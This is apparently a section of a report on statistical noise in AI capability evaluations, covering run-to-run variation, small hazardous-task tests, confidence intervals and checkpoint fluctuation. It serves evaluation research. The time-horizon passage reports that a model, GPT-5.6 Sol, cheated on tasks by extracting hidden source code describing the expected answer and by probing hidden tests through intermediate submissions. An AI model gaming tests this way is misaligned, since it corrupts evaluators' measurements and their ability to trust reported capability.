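Everything an agent writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a small early difference between attempts can grow. With one model at its normal temperature, the typical pair of attempts first differed at the fifth token. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one attempt the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in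 the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. The researchers suggest that longer tasks may amplify such differences, but they didn't test this.

They also calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These calculations leave out question noise, so they apply only to performance on the 500 tasks in the test.

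Newer models also vary between runs, though by different amounts. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three runs each of several commercial models on a test of building web applications. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose grades were 0.001 apart. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the paper notes that its figures do not include variation from the choice of the 32 applications in the test.

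On a very small test, one lucky or unlucky attempt can decide the result. Jarmak found that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks because of a 0.300 advantage on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had disappeared.

Some organisers of public tests now require repeated attempts. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, requires at least five attempts per task. Five attempts reduce answer noise by more than half compared with one. But Terminal-Bench had fewer than 100 tasks when Wang reviewed it, so question noise can still be large.

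### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

Answer noise persists even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.8 points at this setting, and the spread was no smaller than at the normal setting for any of their six pairings of model and harness. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests for processing, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. For the model that typically diverged at the fifth token, temperature 0 only delayed the divergence to the 56th.

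*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, reports two runs of the same model at temperature 0, between which 113 of 980 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. If the tasks were independent, the difference in score between two identical runs would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, because the tasks came from 50 projects and changes within a project often went the same way. In one project, the score rose from 0% to 25%.

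Making a model's answers perfectly repeatable could leave the total noise unchanged. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below one half becomes 0. The variance from sampling answers falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one answer per question stays at 1/4. Collecting more answers per question would reduce the total towards 1/12 at the normal temperature, but would not reduce it at temperature 0.

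Wang observed the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Question noise was larger than answer noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Changing the temperature can also change the ability being measured. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one harness, a model scored 31.4% at its normal temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises testers to collect more answers at the temperature they want to study instead of changing it.

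### Reusing the same questions

A developer who gives every new model the same questions might argue that question noise no longer matters, because the questions cannot cause the score to rise or fall from one assessment to the next.

When a tester uses every question in a fixed set, the choice of questions adds no error to the score on that set, and only answer noise remains. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the error when a tester samples M of the set's N questions to estimate the average difference over the whole set. The part due to the choice of questions is (1 − M/N)S²/M, where S² is the variance of the true difference across questions, and it is zero when M equals N.

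A model's score on a fixed set of questions is different from its ability on tasks of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions.

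Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model answers 50 correctly and another 52, and each model gives the same answers every time, so the second leads by two points on every repeat of the test. On a different 100 questions of the same kind, the first could easily lead, because the standard deviation of each score across such sets is 5 points.

The same problem affects estimates of the gain from added compute. Suppose a fourfold increase in compute raises the chance of success by 40 points on a quarter of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average gain is 10 points. A test of 40 such tasks should contain about ten that benefit, but it could easily contain 13, which would make the measured gain 13 points however many answers the tester collected. Across possible sets of 40 tasks, the standard error of the gain is 2.7 points. Pairing can't remove this error,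 because it comes from differences in how much the tasks benefit from compute rather than in how hard they are. If the developer keeps using the same tasks, the estimate may also be wrong in the same direction at every assessment, whereas errors from fresh sets would tend to average out.

How much question noise cancels depends on how alike the models are. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to do similarly on individual questions. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and emphasised that models with similar scores can succeed on different questions. These findings are compatible because models can be very similar overall and still differ on particular questions. They suggest that reusing questions removes a large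 part of the question noise in many comparisons, but not all of it.

Wang accepts that sometimes only the questions in a fixed set matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a famous unsolved problem. The same could be true of a hazardous-task test if success at one of its tasks would be a serious danger. More often, the tasks represent many others that the testers did not write, and a claim that a model is safe covers those as well.

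Reusing the same questions also helps less when a developer compares one model's score with a warning line, because there is no second model's score to cancel out the effect of question difficulty. If the line represents a level of ability rather than a score on this particular set of questions, all the question noise in the model's score affects the comparison. For 40 tasks and a score near 50%, Wang's model of difficulty implies a standard error of 5.6 points from the choice of questions alone, even with unlimited answers to each.

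## Small tests of hazardous tasks

Some hazardous-task tests have ten or fewer tasks, so a set of 40 is not especially small. Developers still base major decisions partly on these small tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, which required extra safeguards even for use inside OpenAI. One of the outside tests of the model had ten scenarios.

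### Why the tests are small

An expert has to write each task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. Specialists in cyberattacks or virology are unlikely to be cheaper. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, faced the same problem. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

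Testers also want to know how hard a task is for people, which means paying experts to attempt it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The longest tasks are the hardest to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite with 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

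Testers have difficulty sharing their tasks because many must stay secret. A model may learn the solution to a published task during training, so METR keeps about 85% of its suite private, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Publishing a hazardous task can also do harm directly. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software, the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* leaves out the technical details because some systems may still be vulnerable.

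Finally, the runs are long. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network attack, so ten attempts can use a billion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that several older models were given 10 or 15 attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens but only five with the full 100 million. A full METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory this takes a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the usual minimum at one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

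Developers' own tests can be just as small. For the most serious level of biological risk, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists two automated tests, one on designing RNA sequences and one on the protein shell of a virus, alongside evaluations run by people. Anthropic tested the autonomy of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a suite of six AI research tasks. The company also ran 35 of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, a public set, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

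| Test | Area | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges | Network attack | 2 simulated networks | AISI |
| CyScenarioBench | Network attack | 10 scenarios | Irregular |
| Atomic Challenges | Separate cyber skills | 22 challenges | Irregular |
| Cybench, as Anthropic ran it | Hacking puzzles | 35 challenges | *Section 3* |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real products | 226 challenges | Irregular |
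| Automated tests for the higher risk level | Biology | 2 tests | Anthropic |
| AI research suite 1 | Autonomy | 6 tasks | Anthropic |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Autonomy | 228 tasks, 31 of eight hours or more | METR |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because one biology test can contain many separate predictions and a model can spend many hours on one simulated network.

### What a few attempts can establish

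Suppose a model fails every one of n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. A model that succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts will therefore sometimes score 0 out of 10. The bound is 45% after five straight failures, 14% after 20 and 7% after 40. It takes 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

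Whether the attempts were at one task or several determines what the bound applies to. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench puzzles in all ten attempts, according to *Cybench*, a page in the same online summary. Because it succeeded 350 times without a failure, its true failure rate on those puzzles is probably below 1%. But if the 35 puzzles were a random sample of similar ones, the model could still be unable to solve up to 8% of the others.

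When a model has both successes and failures, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies the same reasoning at both ends. The lower limit is the true success rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from 7% to 65%.

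### Why the usual error bars fail

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. The central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues) justifies this approximation only for large samples. With few results, the approximation can be poor, and the standard error is itself estimated from those results. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/10), which is zero. The interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, even though ten failures don't rule out success on a later attempt.

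Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests, each with a known true success rate and between 3 and 100 questions, to check how often 95% intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual interval, which relies on a normal approximation, contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the same results, was also unreliable. Wang treats the normal approximation as adequate above 100 questions, which is reasonable if an error rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is tolerable. Many tests of hazardous tasks have far fewer than 100 questions.

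Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing what the tester believes about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Their prior is uniform, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S successes in N attempts, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

and the middle 95% of it is the interval. This table compares the three methods for ten attempts.

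| Successes in 10 attempts | Usual interval | Exact interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 59% to 98% |

The upper limit for zero successes is 31% here instead of 26% because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The exact interval is slightly wider than necessary on average, which is acceptable in a safety test.

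The main simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because they drew the true success rates from the uniform distribution it assumes. But the Wilson interval, an older formula that needs no prior, also performed well, so the weakness of the usual interval does not depend on that choice of distribution. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

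The Bayesian method is most useful when tasks come in groups. On small tests with grouped questions, even the clustered standard errors Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size.

A uniform prior is still an assumption, and it matters when there are few results. Before a model has attempted a difficult attack, the prior gives it an even chance of succeeding more than half the time. After ten failures and no successes, the estimated success rate is still 8%. That caution may suit a warning system, but the estimate is not neutral. A participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, raised a similar concern about uncertainty in task lengths, saying that with one data point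 per task, the results would depend largely on the prior.

### Three out of ten, then six out of ten

"The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

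The test conditions appear to match. Both versions attempted the same network ten times with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI does not mention a change in the harness in either post. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also compares the two versions' results directly.

The exact intervals are 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so a direct test is better. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would divide the nine successes in the twenty attempts at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The newer version alone would have needed nine successes for the difference to reach the usual 5% level.

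This doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. If their true success rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes between 40 and 50 attempts by each version. The Bayesian calculation gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 60, so the size of any improvement is almost unknown.

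AISI also had evidence of improvement from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never completed. If the earlier version also made ten attempts on Cooling Tower, an exact test combining both networks gives p of about 0.07, which is considerably stronger evidence than The Last Ones provides alone.

Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether the model finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of the ten Mythos attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the Opus 4.6 average. Because the ten attempts varied so much, the Mythos average has a standard error of at least 2 steps. The steps are also not independent,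 since a model that gets stuck at one may never reach the rest. *Measures finer than pass or fail* can help, but 32 steps in one attack provide much less information than 32 separate tasks.

Ten attempts at The Last Ones don't remove the question noise, because The Last Ones is a single task, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also classifies it. In METR's results, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts at just one of these tasks could easily have produced 0 or 10 successes, although the model's average over all of them was near 50%. If the success rates in the mixed third were about one half, an estimate of that average from a single task would have a standard error of 41 percentage points, however many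 times the model attempted it.

AISI did not report how much additional training separated the two checkpoints, so even an exact measurement of the improvement could not be converted into points per doubling of compute.

### Time horizons at the edge of a test

METR has far more tasks than AISI has simulated networks, but its results for the strongest models depend on a few of the longest ones. It summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half of the time. As METR explains, it finds this by fitting a curve equivalent to

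p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the model's chance of success, h is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success declines as tasks get longer.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable values above that length. The upper end of the interval is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. According to METR, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, so the interval covers about eight months of progress at that rate.

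AISI has the same difficulty with its main cyber suite, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview passed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. But at 95% confidence, six out of six is compatible with a model that can do only 61% of such tasks.

With so few long tasks, the estimated horizon can change a lot when a few tasks are removed, and can even fall when a model's results improve. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes after leaving out the public tasks. The reduction came almost entirely from five AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the analyst suspected that the change showed how much a few tasks can matter. The analyst also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every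 task shorter than 15 minutes. This reduced the estimated horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

Changing the tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

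Critics say that little data supports the estimates. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models were in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. This objection goes too far, because METR calculates each interval as though each model had faced its own random draw of tasks. The models took largely the same tasks, so a paired comparison could separate them even where their intervals overlap. The wide intervals are appropriate for claims about a single model's ability, such as that its horizon is still below a danger threshold. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR 2026), one of the original work's main authors acknowledged that many people overstate its precision.

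The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR (2026) scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

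| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, the choice of scoring rule alone would account for more than a year of progress. More runs would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Excluding the disputed attempts didn't help either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

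METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The conclusion may well have been right, but because it relied partly on the trend, it cannot independently confirm that the trend has continued.

### Whether harder tasks make up for small numbers

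A plausible defence of small tests is that one realistic attack reveals more than a hundred quiz questions do. Wang partly accepts this. A model can pass some multiple-choice questions by guessing, but it won't complete a 32-step attack that way. If a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would object that the sample size was one. Similarly, AISI did not need a confidence interval to conclude from the first completion of The Last Ones that a model could carry out the whole attack.

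But a success is this informative only if it was very unlikely beforehand, and in that case the tester should expect a failure, which reveals almost nothing. Information theory makes the trade-off precise. The average information from a pass-or-fail result with success probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A task that a model has an even chance of passing gives 1 bit of information. A task with a 1% chance of success gives 6.6 bits if the model passes, but only 0.08 bits on average over passes and failures. Once models begin to pass such a task regularly, each further pass is less surprising, and Wang argues that the usual statistical standards then apply. The comparison between 3 and 6 completions is one such case.

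On a difficult task, one genuine success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a few failures cannot show that it lacks the ability. A few results are also not enough to show how much the success rate rises with compute.

Wang also contrasts AI tests with job interviews and mathematics exams, where a few hard problems can reveal a lot because the examiner studies how the candidate solved them. Most AI tests give only a pass or fail after hours of work. He concludes that if tests keep getting smaller and harder, each question will probably need to produce more information. Reading the record of an attempt can also show whether a pass was genuine, as the checks on GPT-5.6 Sol did.

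Realistic tests can include hundreds of tasks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Even without pairing the results by challenge, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the challenges are independent, so a 23-point increase is very unlikely to be chance. On the ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose by more, from 27% to 59%. But with one attempt per scenario, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 16 points for a paired comparison, so this 32-point gain would be only two standard errors. Repeated attempts would remove only part of that error.

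The larger test's results are harder to interpret when testers divide it into groups. Irregular classified the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Either the predictions did not match the challenges' actual difficulty for that model, or the groups were small enough for chance to hide the difference.

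## Fluctuation between checkpoints of one training run

Even with unlimited questions and answers, a test would give slightly different scores to neighbouring checkpoints of the same run.

### Why the score moves while the loss barely does

Each training step changes the parameters by an amount that depends on the learning rate, a number the developer sets. The direction of the step comes from one batch of text, so it is partly random, and late in training the parameters jitter around a fairly stable position. The simplest mathematical model of this has one parameter, a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a learning rate η, and a random error of variance σ² in each step's direction. The variance of the parameter then settles at about

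ησ²/(2h)

The typical distance from the bottom of the bowl is therefore proportional to √η, so cutting the learning rate η to a quarter halves the distance. Real training is more complicated, but developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the fluctuation between checkpoints.

The loss changes little between checkpoints because it is nearly flat around its minimum. A small displacement d from the minimum raises the loss by only hd²/2, where h is the curvature, and averaging over many tokens reduces the fluctuation further. A pass-or-fail score is more sensitive. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 30.1% and the most likely wrong option 30.0%, a change of 0.2 percentage points in one of them can turn a pass into a failure with almost no effect on the loss. Results stay the same on questions where the model strongly prefers one option.

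Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to individual questions during training. Many answers kept switching between right and wrong long after the early phase. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the model's overall score and 2.9 points for its score in the multiple-choice category. Some of this variation reflects real learning, because the model trained on about 400 billion tokens in that time.

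If borderline questions flipped between right and wrong independently of each other, a longer test would reduce the fluctuation in scores. The 1.7-point range that Heineman and colleagues found on ARC Challenge implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, since thirty values from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations. On a test of 1,000 questions, about 70 independent questions, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly at any checkpoint, would produce that standard deviation. Ten times as many questions would reduce it to about 0.13 points.

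Heineman and colleagues tested models on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. A 13-billion-parameter model scored about 52%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points over the last thirty checkpoints. Even if every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be only 0.3 points. Gradual learning may explain part of the difference, but many answers probably switch between right and wrong together. A random subset of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler science test, had less checkpoint noise than the full AutoBencher set.

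### Measuring the noise from a single run

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which tests are reliable enough to guide decisions based on small experiments. They used 30 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and their core results cover 465 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They define a test's noise as the relative standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints:

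noise = √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

Here mᵢ is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ is the average score over the n checkpoints. A standard deviation of 1 percentage point around an average of 50% gives a noise of 2%.

This measure needs no extra training, so the researchers checked whether it could replace measures that need more compute. For each of their 20 runs of one-billion-parameter models, they averaged the scores of the final checkpoints so that checkpoint noise would not be mistaken for a difference between runs. They then calculated the spread due to starting parameters and the spread due to data order. They also measured how much each score fluctuated over a whole run, after subtracting the net improvement. Across tests, the noise of the last checkpoints was closely related to all three measures. R², the share of variation that a straight-line relationship explains, was 0.82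 for starting parameters, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for the whole run.

A developer with one run can therefore tell which tests are likely to vary most between runs, but not how large that variation is. R² would be just as high if the spread between runs were always half the checkpoint noise, or always double it, so a developer can't simply use the checkpoint noise as the seed term in the standard error of a comparison.

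The estimate also needs a fair number of checkpoints. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, an estimate from five checkpoints usually had less than a 50% chance of falling within 20% of the estimate from all thirty.

The next table converts the noise of OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, into points and compute. The scores are inferred from the paper's prediction errors. The last column assumes one checkpoint of each model, no other noise, and the slopes of Krajewski and colleagues' curves at these scores. The results are approximate because those slopes come from another family of models.

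| Test | Score | Noise | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable compute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 32% | 6.1% | 2.0 points | 3.3x |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 65% | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 2.1x |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36% | 3.7% | 1.3 points | 1.5x |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 81% | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2x |

Checkpoint noise alone would not hide the gain from a fourfold increase in compute on any of these tests, but it would often hide the gain from a doubling on HumanEval.

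Scores do not clearly fluctuate less between checkpoints in larger models. In OLMo 2 models, the noise on HumanEval fell from 12.4% at about one billion parameters to 3.7% at 32 billion, but part of that drop occurs because noise is measured relative to the score, and the larger model scores higher. On ARC Challenge, the noise fell from 2.1% at about one billion parameters to 1.4% at seven billion, then stayed there as size increased. Nishida and colleagues compared seven models from 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and fluctuation.

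Some developers discard the noisiest tests. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, measured how much scores on ten tests changed from one checkpoint to the next and kept six of the tests. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions from 16 selected subjects of MMLU than from the full test. Dropping noisy tasks is less attractive in tests of hazardous abilities, because tasks at which a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails may be the first sign of a new ability.

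### A limit on how accurate a forecast can look

Checkpoint noise also affects forecasts, because the score being predicted comes from one checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues used scaling laws fitted to small models to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B. They conjecture that the larger model's noise sets a lower limit on the error that such a forecast can meaningfully achieve.

The reasoning is easiest to see with squared errors. If c is the standard deviation of the target's score between checkpoints, the expected squared error of a forecast is

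(systematic error)² + (variance of the fitted prediction) + c²

A forecaster who knew the run's average level exactly would still miss the score of a single checkpoint by about 0.8c on average. This limit applies to the average error over many forecasts, because any one forecast can come closer by luck.

The same prediction error can mean different things depending on the noise. Heineman and colleagues name four tests on which the prediction missed by about 2 to 3% of the score. The noise was 0.2% on TriviaQA, 0.6% on MMLU, 1.2% on SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and 5.6% on MBPP+ (programming). The error on TriviaQA was more than ten times the noise, so it almost certainly reflects a fault in the fitted curve. On MBPP+ the error was about half the noise, and the same forecast could have looked perfect or far worse at the next checkpoint. Other tables in the paper put the MBPP+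 error above 30%, which is another reason not to treat the small error as evidence of predictability.

Noisier tests tended to have larger forecast errors, as they should if the argument is right, with a correlation of 0.653 across the 30 tests. But noise then accounts for only about 43% of the variation in error between tests, and badly fitting curves could explain much of the rest. The 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.4 to 0.8 if the tests were independent, but several are variants of the same mathematics problems. The researchers also divided both the error and the noise by the score. Low scores inflate both, so some correlation would appear even if noise had no effect on forecasts. On one mathematics test the model scored only 7%, so a miss of 1.1 points became an error of 15%.

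### Averaging several checkpoints

Averaging the scores of five checkpoints reduces the checkpoint noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, if the fluctuations are independent. This average requires four more evaluations than scoring a single checkpoint, but no more training.

When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each small model before fitting their curves, the forecast improved on 20 of 30 tests. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 27 to 84 points on one variant of GSM8K. Five of the 20 improvements were of 0.01 points or less. Without those five, the forecast improved on 15 tests and got worse on 10. If averaging were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in five. The error for the average score over all 30 tests fell from 1.03 to 0.86 points.

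Averaging across checkpoints also helped with a simpler task, predicting which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Predictions based on small models' mean scores over the 30 tests were right 71.3% of the time with checkpoint averaging and 68.9% without.

Another method is to average the checkpoints' parameters, which produces a single new model to test. Nishida and colleagues show that when the parameters differ only slightly, the new model's score should be close to the average of the checkpoints' separate scores. In practice it was slightly higher. Averaging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 47.7% to 48.3% or more, depending on the number of checkpoints, and lowered the score's standard deviation from 0.6 to about 0.4 points. This may be because the average of several positions scattered around the bottom of the bowl is usually nearer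 the bottom than any one of them.

The improvement was smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the standard deviation fell only from 2.9 to about 2.4 points. Averaging just two independent checkpoints should have reduced it to 2.1. Evidently, either the deviations of neighbouring checkpoints were partly correlated or the model was still learning. Averaging over a short window removes neither effect.

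*MaP*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), tried to separate checkpoint noise from answer noise. (This is a different Wang from the one who wrote *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.) It measured how often a later checkpoint scored higher than an earlier one. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, the later checkpoint scored higher in only 54% of pairs on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Averaging the parameters of four checkpoints raised this share to 70%, and the share rose on 13 of 14 tests.

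In another experiment with four mathematics and programming tests, Wang and colleagues combined parameter averaging with a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For the same size of model, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 83% to 87% with averaged parameters alone, to 86% with the 16-attempt score alone, and to 90% with both. Each method seems to remove noise that the other does not. However, the 16-attempt score measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, rather than how reliably it does so.

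### When one particular checkpoint matters

The average score of neighbouring checkpoints describes the training run rather than the one checkpoint that people will use. Suppose the warning threshold is 38%, five neighbouring checkpoints average 37%, and the checkpoint the developer plans to release scores 39%. The average is below the threshold, but the model to be released may be at or above it.

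The checkpoint's extra two points could be luck or a real improvement. If it happened to get a few borderline questions right, it would probably do no better than its neighbours on new questions, and the average would be the better estimate of its ability. If the last training steps improved many answers together, the advantage would persist. A tester can check by giving all the checkpoints a second set of questions and seeing whether the same one leads again. The large fluctuations on AutoBencher suggest that some deviations extend across thousands of questions, so averaging may remove real differences as well as luck.

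If the developer releases the model with averaged parameters, the difficulty disappears, provided that the tester tests that model.

Developers often choose the checkpoint with the highest score, which biases the reported result upward. Among ten equally capable checkpoints, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their expected score. With a standard deviation of 2 points, as on HumanEval, the best-scoring checkpoint would score about 3 points too high. *DyJR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, warns about this bias. In its own comparison, every run scored highest at the last checkpoint tested, so the best and last scores were the same. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky answers.

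### Tests in the middle of a run

If a rule requires a test at every fourfold increase in compute, a test can fall due in the middle of a run. For example, if the last model tested took 10²⁵ operations and the new run will take 10²⁶, the test is due when the new run is 40% complete. The learning rate may still be high at that point. If it is ten times as high as it will be near the end, the bowl model implies that the parameters jitter about three times as widely as they will then.

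More seriously, the test will probably understate the capability already within the developer's reach. In the bowl model, the jitter adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss, and lowering the learning rate removes most of this with relatively little further training. Comparing a finished older model with an unfinished newer one therefore makes the gain from compute look too small. This error is systematic, so testing more questions or more mid-run checkpoints would not correct it.

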